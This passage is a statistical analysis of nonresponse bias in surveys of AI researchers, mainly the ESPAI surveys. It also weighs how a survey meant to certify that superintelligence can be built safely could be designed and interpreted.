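| List | Share who say superintelligence can be built safely |
|---|---|
| All authors | 85% |
| Safety specialists | 40% |
| Frontier company staff | 90% |
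| Mixture, groups weighted by size | 84% |
| Mixture, groups weighted equally | 72% |

At an 80 percent threshold, three of these surveys would support lifting the ban and two would not, even though each person's opinion is the same in every row.

The best argument for inviting all authors is that the list follows a public rule and nobody gets on it by holding a particular opinion. The list is also international, which would help if the United States and China both had to accept the result. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* shows Tsinghua University in Beijing as the most common affiliation. The main argument against inviting all authors is that most have never worked on controlling a superintelligence. Critics could also say that such a survey is biased toward yes, because people whose careers depend on AI progress can outvote the specialists.

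Safety specialists know the methods and how they have failed. Many of them would also be hard to convince, so their agreement would be unusually strong evidence. But people often enter the field because they are worried, and a company could reasonably complain that a survey of them is biased toward "no" from the start. The surveyor would also have to decide who qualifies as a specialist. One fairly neutral approach would be to list everyone who has published a paper on safety, in any venue, but someone would still have to decide which papers count.

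Frontier company staff have the best access to the systems and to the unpublished evidence about them. But their salaries and shares may depend on the answer, and their employers control much of the information needed to list them. Tegmark's proposal for independent reviewers without a financial stake would exclude them. *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than a thousand employees signed a warning that AI could advance beyond human control, is some evidence that surveying staff would not automatically produce a "yes". However, employees risk much less by supporting research into ways to slow down than by telling the government that their employer's main product is unsafe.

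The fourth option is a stratified mixture, in which the surveyor divides the population into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Climate surveys have also reported experts' answers by specialism. Separate samples keep small groups from disappearing from the results. If a surveyor drew 1,000 names at random from the 26,000 people in the example, only about 38 would be safety specialists, and at a 15 percent response rate about six would answer. With stratification, the surveyor could invite several hundred specialists.

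With a mixture, people can still argue over who counts, because someone has to choose the weights. Anyone who does so after seeing the answers can choose the outcome. In the example, weighting the groups equally instead of by size lowers the result from 84 percent to 72 percent.

The mixture is still the best of the four, provided that the surveyor publishes each group's result separately. The Statement calls for "broad" consensus, and 84 percent agreement is hard to call broad if most of the safety specialists disagree. A government that saw only the combined figure would miss that disagreement. The surveyor would also need a rule for people who belong to several groups. AI World analyzed NeurIPS 2025 and found that many leading authors now hold both a university post and a research position at a major AI laboratory.

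## How wrong can a survey be when 85 percent do not answer?

Even with a perfect invitation list, a surveyor learns nothing about the opinions of people who don't respond. If 15 percent respond, the result could still be accurate, or it could be wrong by more than 70 percentage points, depending on how much the other 85 percent differ from those who answered.

### Two formulas for the bias

Let *f* be the response rate, *s* the share of respondents who hold an opinion, and *u* the share of nonrespondents who hold it. The true share among everyone invited, *t*, is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

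*t* = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *u*

The surveyor reports *s*, so the error is *s* − *t*. Substituting the expression for *t* gives:

nonresponse bias = (1 − *f*) × (*s* − *u*)

The bias is the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the difference between those who answered and those who didn't. Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018), in *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness?*, call this a well-known expression. In the invented survey from earlier, 83 percent of the eligible people did not answer the safety question, and 72 percent of them would have said yes, compared with 90 percent of respondents. The difference is 18 points, so the bias is 83 percent of 18, or about 15 points.

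At a response rate of 15 percent, the bias in a survey's average is 85 percent of the difference between people who answered and people who didn't. Doubling the response rate to 30 percent would reduce the bias by less than a fifth if that difference stayed the same.

This formula sorts people into those who answer and those who don't. In practice, a researcher might answer on a quiet afternoon and ignore the same email in the week before a conference deadline. The Dutch statistician Jelke Bethlehem therefore gave each person a chance of answering. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, use Bethlehem's version from 1988:

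nonresponse bias = (covariance between the opinion and the chance of answering) / (average chance of answering)

Covariance measures how far two things rise and fall together. Here, a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. For each person, we multiply the difference between their opinion and the average opinion by the difference between their chance of answering and the average chance. The covariance is the average of these products. In the invented survey, the confident researchers had a one in five chance of answering and the doubters a one in fifteen chance, which gives a covariance of 0.025. Dividing by the average chance of answering, one in six, again gives 15 points.

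Nonresponse causes no bias if an opinion is unrelated to the chance of answering, because the covariance is then zero. If the two are related, a low average chance of answering magnifies the error. Jabkowski and colleagues illustrate this with a population evenly split on a trait that is weakly correlated with answering. The bias is about 4 points at a response rate of 56 percent and almost 6 points at 43 percent. With the same correlation, it would be about 12 points at 15 percent.

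The covariance also differs between questions. ESPAI respondents could be typical of the field in their forecasts of when robots will fold laundry but not in their opinions on extinction.

### The worst case

A cautious surveyor might refuse to assume anything about the people who didn't answer. Perhaps none of them hold the opinion, or perhaps all of them do. Putting *u* = 0 and *u* = 1 into the first formula gives the *worst-case bounds*, the lowest and highest true shares that are compatible with the answers:

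lowest = *f* × *s*

highest = *f* × *s* + (1 − *f*)

Suppose a certifying survey has a 15 percent response rate and 90 percent of respondents say superintelligence can be built safely. Then 13.5 percent of the people invited have said yes and 1.5 percent have said no. The true share could be anywhere from 13.5 to 98.5 percent. The range is always as wide as the nonresponse rate, so it narrows slowly as more people answer:

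| Response rate | Lowest true share if 90% of respondents agree | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.5% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 27% | 97% |
| 60% | 54% | 94% |
| 80% | 72% | 92% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 90.5% |

The range is also lopsided. When nearly all respondents agree, the true share can be far lower than the reported one but not much higher. In the first row, the survey could overstate agreement by as much as 76.5 points but understate it by at most 8.5 points.

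In ESPAI's 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. The same calculation gives a range of about 6 to 91 percent for this finding. Even the lower figure represents about 1,000 researchers who gave that answer.

These formulas do not include the number of answers, and Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, show how little that number can matter. Their example is a long-running study that chose 6,812 young Americans at random in 1979. In 1991 it had employment data for 5,556 of them, and 78 percent of those had jobs. Since 18 percent of the sample was missing, the true employment rate could be anywhere from 64 to 82 percent. Sampling error widened that range by only about a point at each end. Horowitz and Manski concluded that nonresponse is the larger problem unless the sample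 is quite small or nearly everyone responds.

Three statisticians had already calculated such bounds in 1954 for Alfred Kinsey's report on sexual behavior, but few later researchers took up the idea. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of the 1980 General Social Survey, explains why. If a quarter of people don't respond and half of the respondents are women, the share of women could be anywhere from 37.5 to 62.5 percent. The analysis dismisses ranges this wide as meaningless. We already know without a survey that the share of women is in that range. When only 15 percent of people respond, the bounds are much wider.

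Horowitz and Manski defend the bounds on the grounds that people who disagree about the missing answers can still agree on them. Anyone who wants a narrower range has to state an assumption, which others can dispute. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this approach to a summer 2024 presidential poll by the New York Times and Siena College. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 answers, a response rate of 1.4 percent. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump, with a margin of sampling error of about 2.5 points.

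Dominitz and Manski calculated a margin that covers nonresponse as well as chance, and moved the estimate to the middle of the possible range:

| Assumption about the voters who did not answer | Estimate for Trump |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% ± 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% prefer Trump | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| Their support for Trump is up to 10 points lower than respondents' | 49.5% ± 5.1 |

Almost all of the precision in the last row comes from the assumption, even though the row looks like an ordinary poll result. The assumption also changes Trump's lead to a tie.

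Pollsters usually weight the answers, counting some more than others so that respondents match the population on known traits such as age. Dominitz and Manski point out that weighting does not narrow the worst-case bounds, because the nonrespondents in each age group could still hold any opinion. Weighting helps only if respondents and nonrespondents of the same age hold similar opinions.

Suppose the surveyor assumes that agreement among nonrespondents is within 10 points of the 90 percent found among respondents to the certifying survey. The range for the true share then shrinks from 13.5–98.5 percent to 81.5–98.5 percent. The narrower range is credible only if there is good evidence for the 10-point assumption.

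### When one side answers more often

It is easier to judge how much more willing one group is to answer than to guess the opinions of people who did not answer. The *response ratio*, *k*, is the response rate among people who hold one view divided by the rate among people who hold the other. If 20 percent of confident researchers respond and 10 percent of doubters do, *k* is 2.

Suppose the doubters respond at a rate *a*, and the confident researchers at *k* times that rate. If the true share of confident researchers is *t*, then *t* × *k* × *a* of the people invited answer yes and (1 − *t*) × *a* answer no. The share of yes answers in the survey is:

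*s* = *tk* / (*tk* + 1 − *t*)

The rate *a* cancels out. Solving for *t* gives the correction:

true share = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

This is simpler in terms of odds. A result of 90 percent means nine yes answers for every no. If the confident researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true ratio is three to one, or 75 percent. The table applies this to a survey with a 15 percent response rate and 90 percent agreement:

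| Response ratio (*k*) | True share who say it can be built safely | Response rate among them | Response rate among doubters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 14.3% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 82% | 16.5% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 18% | 6% |
| 5 | 64% | 21% | 4.2% |

The surveyor would see the same thing in all five cases: 15 percent responded and 90 percent of them said yes.

Small differences in response rates can have large effects here because so few respondents are doubters. If people who agree are twice as likely to respond as doubters, actual agreement is only 8 points lower than the survey reports, but the share of doubters is 18 percent instead of 10. If they are three times as likely to respond, the share of doubters is 25 percent.

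The ratio of response rates also helps in judging how plausible the worst-case bounds are. The true share could be as low as 13.5 percent only if every confident researcher answered and fewer than 2 percent of doubters did. Confident researchers would then be about 58 times as likely to answer as doubters, which hardly anyone would consider realistic. The upper bound is less extreme, since it requires doubters to be only about seven times as likely to answer as confident researchers.

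The same formula can correct ESPAI's 38 percent. The true share was 23 percent if worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as the others, and 55 percent if they were half as likely. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar calculation in the discussion below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), replying to a critic who doubted that a survey with a 15 percent response rate could represent the field. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, he wrote, a result of 40 percent would fall to about 20, but he found even a ratio of 2 implausibly large for a survey presented as about AI progress. He considered a ratio of about 1.5 in either direction more realistic, which would put the true share between 30 and 50 percent.

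Christiano added that an error of that size is probably comparable to the survey's other errors. The effect of question wording supports this. Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three more direct ways, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. The difference between 38 and 51 percent is about what a response ratio of 1.7 would produce.

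A survey meant to certify safety has less room for such an error. At the same ratio of 1.5, a reported 90 percent agreement on safety would correspond to a true figure of 86 percent, and the share of doubters would be 14 percent instead of 10. Whether that difference matters depends on how much doubt a government will accept and whether 1.5 is the right ratio.

### What are 2,778 answers worth?

Nearly 2,800 answers sounds like a lot, but a large survey can be no more accurate than a very small random one. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how small. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of any survey average as the product of three terms:

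error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The first term, *ρ*, is the correlation between holding the opinion and answering the survey. The second depends on how much of the population is missing. The third, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is largest when the population is evenly split. The formula is exact as long as people answer truthfully. It is essentially Bethlehem's formula with the covariance rewritten as a correlation.

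A random sample of *n* people, drawn from a large population in which everyone answers, typically misses the true share by *σ*/√*n*. Setting that equal to the error above and solving for *n* gives the *effective sample size*, the number of random answers that would be about as accurate as the survey:

effective sample size ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*<sup>2</sup>

With a response rate of 15 percent and a correlation of 0.05, ESPAI's 2,778 answers would be about as accurate as 71 random ones (0.176 × 400). The usual margin of error for its 38 percent is just under 2 points with 2,778 answers, but about 11 points with 71.

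In ESPAI, a correlation of 0.05 between being worried and answering would mean that about 17.6 percent of worried researchers answered, compared with 13.8 percent of the others. The true share of worried researchers would then be 32 percent. Meng notes that another statistician called a correlation of this size "extremely modest", and the response ratio it implies, about 1.3, is smaller than the 1.5 Christiano considered realistic. At a ratio of 1.5, the 2,778 answers would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 25 randomly sampled researchers.

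Meng's formula also leaves out the number of answers. If the field were ten times as large and people responded in the same way, 27,780 answers would still be worth only about 71 random ones. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations. For a fixed correlation, a survey's error relative to that of an equally large random sample grows with the square root of the population size. In his best-known example, Meng used a large survey about the 2016 U.S. presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as 400 random ones.

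The error in that example is only about 2.5 points, which is typical for a random sample of 400. But with millions of answers, the usual margin of error would be less than a tenth of a point, so people would trust the result too much.

The correlation in Meng's election example isn't directly comparable to the one assumed for ESPAI, which is ten times larger. When very few people answer, even a large response ratio produces a small correlation. In an evenly split population, an error of 2.5 points requires a correlation of 0.005 if 1 percent respond, and about 0.02 if 15 percent do. The response ratio is therefore easier to interpret for a survey of researchers.

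Meng's formula helps surveyors decide where to spend money. At a correlation of 0.05, doubling the response rate from 15 to 30 percent would raise the effective sample size from 71 to 171. Halving the correlation instead would raise it to 282. A surveyor with a limited budget may therefore do better to find out which kinds of people aren't answering and pursue them than to collect more answers from anyone willing.

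Very high response rates are an exception. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a survey of 99 percent of a population has almost no error even if it is somewhat biased. A small bias is very hard to overcome at response rates much below that, though people tend to assume that the error shrinks steadily as the rate rises. At a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 400 if half the population responds, 1,600 if 80 percent do, and 39,600 if 99 percent do.

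Unlike a biased survey, a random sample of 71 people becomes more informative when it is repeated. Repeated samples would miss in different directions, so their average would get closer to the truth, whereas a biased survey repeated in the same way would make roughly the same mistake each time. As Christiano argued in defense of ESPAI, this does less harm when measuring changes in agreement than when measuring its level. If the bias stays about the same, a rise in agreement from one round to the next is probably real.

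None of these calculations can establish the actual correlation. Meng explains that the answers contain no direct information about it, because they all come from respondents. In the election, Meng could compare the survey with the official vote count. A survey of researchers has no such count, so any estimate of the correlation has to rely on other information.

### Does a low response rate predict bias?

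Researchers who have compared many surveys have mostly found only a weak relationship, or none, between response rate and accuracy, although one might expect a strong one from these formulas.

The best-known comparisons of nonresponse rates and bias are two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Robert Groves, an American survey methodologist, published the first in 2006 and the second with Emilia Peytcheva in 2008. The second covered 59 studies that could measure nonresponse bias, for instance by checking official records for people who did and didn't answer. The U.S. National Academies report that it found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. They conclude that surveyors can't count on fixing bias by spending more money and effort to raise the response rate.

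A newer meta-analysis by Cornesse and Bosnjak, which combined 69 papers that measured how representative surveys were, found that surveys with higher response rates tended to be more representative. Surveys conducted only online, as ESPAI was, tended to be less representative than those using other methods. Some of the papers compared respondents with everyone in the original sample, using traits known for both groups. Others compared respondents with a trusted outside source such as a census.

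The newest large study again found no effect. Jabkowski and colleagues examined 776 European surveys conducted since 1999 as part of four long-running projects. To measure bias without any information about nonrespondents, they looked at married couples who live with no one else. Apart from a few same-sex couples, half of the people in these households are women. If 60 percent of the respondents from these households are women, the survey has too few husbands.

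Response rates fell in all four projects. In the European Values Study, the average dropped from 65 percent in 1999 to 49 percent in 2017. The imbalance between husbands and wives did not grow, and surveys with lower response rates were not more biased. But many surveys were still biased. In each project, between 20 and 25 percent had an imbalance so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time.

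The way a survey is conducted may explain some of that bias, though the evidence conflicts. Rybak (2023) used the same measure on two of the projects and found less bias in postal surveys than in face-to-face interviews. But Jabkowski and colleagues suspect that some surveys in France and the Netherlands were very unbalanced because people filled in the questionnaire themselves.

These studies are only partly reassuring for a survey of AI researchers. The median response rates in Jabkowski and colleagues' four projects were between 47 and 60 percent, so their finding may not hold at 15 percent. They also tested only one trait, whether the husband or the wife took part, which has little to do with whether people who distrust AI companies answer an email about AI safety. Many of the papers behind Cornesse and Bosnjak's result also compared traits such as age and education, because a census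 doesn't record opinions.

The formulas and the meta-analyses are compatible, because the response rate limits how large the bias can be but doesn't determine how large it is. A survey with a 70 percent response rate has a bias of 6 points if respondents and nonrespondents differ by 20 points. A survey with a 15 percent response rate has a bias of only 1.7 points if they differ by 2. Across real surveys, the difference between respondents and nonrespondents varies so much from question to question that it can easily obscure the effect of the response rate.

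A high response rate still gives some protection, because it limits how much more likely one group can be to answer than another. The critic in the discussion of ESPAI pointed out that several medical journals want response rates above 60 percent. If 60 percent of researchers respond and 90 percent of respondents agree, confident researchers can be at most about eight times as likely to answer as doubters. The limit is 3.5 times at an 80 percent response rate and 58 times at 15 percent, so a surveyor with a 15 percent response rate needs other evidence that the ratio is small.

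Raising the response rate can make a result less accurate. Suppose that, in the invented survey, an AI company urges its staff to take part, and another 150 researchers answer the question, all of them confident. The response rate for that question doubles from 17 to 33 percent. Reported agreement rises from 90 to 95 percent, although the true share is still 75 percent.

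## Do worried or dismissive researchers answer more often?

Critics of ESPAI suspect that researchers who worry about AI answer more often than those who dismiss the danger. Nobody has surveyed a random sample of the majority who did not respond, so the evidence is indirect, though some of it is quite informative.

### Why opinion could affect participation

*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) is an influential account of why people take part in surveys. In this account, people differ in how much they care about each feature of a request, such as its topic, sponsor, length or payment. Each feature has some *leverage* over a person, which can push them toward answering or refusing. Its effect also depends on its *salience*, meaning how prominent the surveyor makes it.

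A surveyor could get quite different results from the same invitation list by changing the email's subject line. Suppose one researcher on the list worries about AI and wants to say so, another thinks the worry is silly and doesn't want to encourage it, and a third has no opinion but could use $50. An email headed "Survey on human extinction from AI" would attract the first and put off the second, while one headed "$50 for 15 minutes" would appeal mainly to the third.

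*The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* uses the theory to predict that people will cooperate more with surveys on topics that interest them, that payment will weaken this tendency, and that the extra participation will bias statistics related to the topic. *Science and survey management* draws on the same theory to suggest that larger payments may help recruit people who don't care about the topic. ESPAI's $50 payment could therefore have reduced bias as well as raising the response rate.

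A survey's topic can affect whether people take part before they see any questions. In *The role of topic interest and topic salience in online panel web surveys*, Keusch cites a 1997 finding that interest in the topic named in an email's subject line strongly influences whether people open the email or delete it unread. Keusch also mentions a German study in which 92 percent of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason to take part in a survey. But all 2,000 had just agreed to take part in one, so their answers may not explain why others refuse.

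*Support for the Survey Sponsor and Nonresponse Bias* gives more direct evidence from an experiment. Researchers who already knew how much certain people supported the March of Dimes, an American health charity, mailed them a survey. Some letters named the charity as the sponsor and others named the University of Michigan. More people answered the university's survey, but support for the charity increased participation equally under both names. Both sets of respondents included too many supporters, which biased the answers to questions related to support. The bias was greater when the letter named the charity.

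Hiding a sponsor with a known agenda therefore reduced the bias but did not remove it. Support had the same effect on participation in both surveys but caused more bias in one, possibly because that survey had a lower response rate. If 40 percent of supporters and 30 percent of other people answer, supporters are 1.3 times as likely to answer. If the rates are 20 and 10 percent, the gap is still 10 points, but supporters are twice as likely to answer.

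### Which side would answer?

The theory allows bias in either direction. Worried researchers might answer because they think the subject is important and want governments to hear about it. AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. Many of them know about ESPAI and like it, and a few wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. Dismissive researchers might refuse because they expect journalists to turn their answers into another story about extinction.

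Dismissive researchers might instead be more likely to answer. One who has read several such stories might respond to correct the record, while a worried researcher might decline because of their employer or because forecasts of rapid progress could encourage companies to race. People with strong opinions on either side might also answer more often than those without. ESPAI would then overstate how divided the field is but could still get the share of worried researchers about right.

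Many skeptics took part in ESPAI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Some of them may have been thinking of the general public rather than worried colleagues. When asked which rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 39 percent of respondents chose faster than the current speed and 35 percent chose slower. The answers would have been different if most respondents had been campaigners for a slowdown, but they can't show whether skeptics responded as often as everyone else.

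### Checking the nonrespondents in public records

In 2023 the ESPAI team drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and used public information to make their best guess at each person's gender, region, citation count, year of starting a PhD and whether they worked in industry or academia. Only this part of the evidence covers people who never opened the survey.

For some groups, Grace and colleagues compare respondents with nonrespondents, and for others they compare the group's response rate with the *base rate*, the rate among everyone contacted. The last column of the table converts both comparisons into approximate response rates, using ESPAI's overall rate of 15 percent.

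| Group | Difference reported | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as nonrespondents | 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as nonrespondents | 10% |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | 13% |

If a group is *c* times as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and the overall response rate is *f*, its own response rate is:

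*fc* / (*fc* + 1 − *f*)

The two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse. AI Impacts later wrote that women participated at 66 percent of the base rate, but the paper's figure implies about 70 percent. The mistake hardly matters when 15 percent of people respond, but if 60 percent responded, the same figure would mean that women participated at 83 percent of the base rate.

The difference for industry is too large to be chance, unless very few people in the samples worked in industry. The difference for women is less certain because only about one in ten people in either group was a woman, so it may depend on roughly 30 female respondents.

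These gaps are large, but they affect the results only if the groups hold different opinions, and mostly they don't. Industry and academia had the same median estimate of the risk, and highly cited researchers gave much the same answers as everyone else. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but there are too few of them to change the overall result much.

Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia are the exception. They expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents. Their median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those educated in Europe or North America. People from Asia were less likely to respond, and AI Impacts concludes that a survey without this bias would have found more risk. The effect is probably small. If people from Asia make up 40 percent of the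 field and are 10 points more likely to be worried, their lower response rate would reduce the share of worried researchers in the survey by only 0.6 points.

### What can weighting fix?

A surveyor who knows that a group is underrepresented can give its answers more weight. Suppose people in industry make up 30 percent of nonrespondents but only 18 percent of respondents, roughly matching the 61 percent in the table. With a response rate of 15 percent, their share of everyone invited is:

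0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 30% = 28.2%

Now suppose that 30 percent of the respondents in industry are worried, compared with 40 percent of the others.

| | Share of respondents | Share of everyone invited | Weight | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 18% | 28.2% | 1.57 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 82% | 71.8% | 0.88 | 40% |

Each weight is the group's share of everyone invited divided by its share of respondents. Weighting lowers the worried share only from 38.2 to 37.2 percent, even though industry researchers are seriously underrepresented among respondents and the groups differ in opinion by 10 points.

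Weighting fails if opinion affects who answers within each group. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer as others, both in industry and elsewhere, the true share of worried researchers would be 23 percent. Weighting would still give 37 percent, removing 1 point of a 15-point error.

The surveyor can't weight responses by opinion, though doing so would solve the problem. The weight for worried researchers would be their share of everyone invited divided by their share of respondents, and the first of these is what the survey was supposed to find out. Universities and public profiles can show roughly how many researchers work in industry, but there is no such record of their opinions about extinction.

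*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data published by AI Impacts, covers only the questions about dates and doesn't weight the answers for nonresponse. It does combine the question about automating all tasks and the one about automating all jobs into a single forecast, giving them equal influence although more people answered the first. That forecast gave a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2073, compared with 2047 in the earlier analysis of tasks alone. Weighting for region would probably have moved the date by a year or so at most.

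### Did people know what they were refusing?

AI Impacts' main defense against the suspicion of bias is that its invitation was vague. People can hardly refuse a survey over extinction questions they don't know about. In terms of leverage-salience theory, the team gave the topic of risk as little salience as it could.

AI Impacts doubts that many researchers guessed more about the survey from the organizers' names or an earlier round. In 2024 only four respondents mentioned Grace in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. The 2016 survey, conducted when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, had a somewhat higher response rate and the same 5 percent median for extremely bad outcomes. The 2023 invitation linked to earlier rounds, but the abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about dates, and the page on the 2022 survey doesn't mention extinction early on.

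This makes a mass boycott over the extinction questions unlikely. But the general topic could still have attracted some people more than others, because someone fascinated by the future of AI might also take its risks more seriously. The charity experiment is another reason for caution, since supporters were more willing to answer even when the letter didn't mention the charity.

In 2022 Grace also varied the logos and affiliations in the invitations, using combinations of AI Impacts, the University of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute (which studied threats to human survival) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some versions had none. With every combination of logos, 8 to 9 percent of people responded before the later reminders. Response rates varied more with the listed affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially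 low for Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute.

Grace says this was not a careful experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent out tiny batches, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and concentrated on whichever versions looked promising. If two versions had each gone to 200 people, chance alone could easily have produced a 5-point gap between them.

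Even a perfect version of this test could miss a difference in who responds, because it compares only response rates. Suppose half the field is worried. Under one logo, 9 percent of both worried and unworried researchers might answer, while under another, 12 percent of the worried and 6 percent of the rest might. Both logos would have a response rate of 9 percent, but the odds that a respondent is worried would be twice as high under the second. To detect this, AI Impacts would need to compare the opinions of people who answered under each logo.

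### Did people leave when they saw the questions?

In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, and 492 of them (15 percent) answered no questions. They could see at most three pages of questions before the software required an answer, and only the third page mentioned human extinction. Many of them probably left before reaching that page.

If all 492 left because they found the questions alarmist, counting them as unworried would lower the share who gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome only from 38 to 32 percent. Counting them all as worried would raise it to 47 percent. This check doesn't cover the 15,189 people who never opened the survey, a group about 30 times as large.

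Only 5 percent of people who began answering the 2023 survey left before the end. AI Impacts argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, many others would have left when they came across such questions unexpectedly. This is probably the best of the indirect arguments, because it uses the behavior of people who hadn't known what was coming. But someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey, and will get $50 for finishing it, may put up with questions that would have stopped them from starting.

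The argument is weaker for 2022, when 27 percent of respondents failed to finish. Of the 738 people who answered anything, only 559 answered the question about how good or bad advanced AI would be. Forty-eight percent of those 559 gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who left before that question was unworried, the figure for all 738 would have been 36 percent, close to the 38 percent found in 2023. The apparent fall in worry between the two rounds could therefore be partly due to dismissive researchers leaving in 2022 and staying in 2023. There is no direct evidence for this, and people could have left for other reasons, such as the length of the questionnaire.

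### Do a few enthusiasts drive the result?

The survey does not seem to have attracted mostly people with a strong interest in AI risk. In 2023 only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer for which the survey's example was having a particular interest in the subject. Only 7.6 percent said the same about when such machines would arrive.

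We can test how much this group could matter by making the most hostile assumption about it. Suppose that all of the 10.3 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that none of them should have been in the survey. Removing them gives:

(38 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 31%

So almost a third of the remaining respondents would still be worried. This overcorrects, because an unbiased survey would include some people with a strong interest in the subject, and not all of them would be worried.

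AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about these social impacts, meaning the subject had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire because they feel strongly about it, so the match is good evidence that committed activists didn't produce the 5 percent median.

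The paper's figures on how worry varies with interest are inconsistent. One table shows that 71 percent of people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject gave more than a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. But another table gives a median of 5 percent for the same high-interest group, which is impossible if 71 percent of them were above 10 percent. At least one of the tables must contain an error, so the 71 percent figure should not be used as evidence that interest and worry are correlated.

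The median is also less robust than these checks suggest. Fifty-eight percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up only half of the field. At any higher ratio, the true median would be below 5 percent. A commenter on the survey suspected that many respondents wrote 5 percent to mean "small chance, don't know". If so, the median could be stable even among people who have very little interest in the subject and not much of an opinion about it.

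All the checks in this group have a larger limitation, because they only rearrange or remove the answers of people who took part. They can show that enthusiasts didn't dominate the results, but they can't account for dismissive researchers who never opened the survey. Removing the most interested respondents leaves a worried share of 31 percent. If the worried people in that remaining group were twice as likely to answer as the unworried, the true share would be 18 percent, and nothing about the respondents would look unusual.

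### Twelve explanations for refusing

In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link they could use to explain quickly why they didn't want to take its survey. Out of tens of thousands of people invited, 12 used it.

Two of the 12 wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, though they also had other reasons. One concern was that the results would help people who advocate slowing AI progress. The other was that "long-term" risks would draw attention away from "systemic problems". A dismissive researcher might give either reason, and both support the suspicion that ESPAI misses some people because of their opinions.

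AI Impacts says such refusals might make up about 10 percent of nonrespondents, thinks the real figure is probably lower, and expects only a small effect either way. The arithmetic for ESPAI supports that. Ten percent of the 85 percent who didn't answer is 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If everyone in that 8.5 percent is unworried, and the rest of the field resembles the respondents, the share of worried researchers falls from 38 to 35 percent. If such refusals make up 2 in 12 nonrespondents instead, the share falls to 33 percent.

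Twelve replies are too few to support a precise figure. Even if they were a random selection, the share who refused because of the consequences could be anywhere from 2 to 48 percent. They almost certainly weren't random, because people with a complaint have more reason to click on such a link. But AI Impacts points out that "I don't have time" can also reflect an opinion, since a more concerned person might have found the time.

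The same number of refusals would damage a certifying survey more if they came from doubters. Suppose 90 percent of respondents say superintelligence can be built safely, and 10 percent of nonrespondents are doubters who refused on principle. If everyone else resembles the respondents, the true share of doubters is nearly 18 percent, compared with 10 percent among respondents.

### The dispute over 15 percent

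Much of this argument took place in January 2024, in the comments on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users are concerned about AI risk. The commenter whose objections Christiano answered had conducted surveys herself and had cited earlier ESPAI results. She thought many researchers were unconcerned about AI risk and so hadn't opened the survey. She also suspected that respondents were younger, earned less, and were more likely to work in universities and to know about the earlier surveys. The comparison with public records supports her on seniority and industry.

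Christiano asked her how large she thought the bias was. He doubted that the response ratio was 2 or more, partly because of what statisticians call the piranha problem. If an opinion only loosely related to the invitation could double a person's chance of answering, dozens of other traits should be able to do the same. They can't all have effects that large, because they would interfere with one another. He estimated a ratio of about 1.5 because the largest demographic differences in participation were roughly that size.

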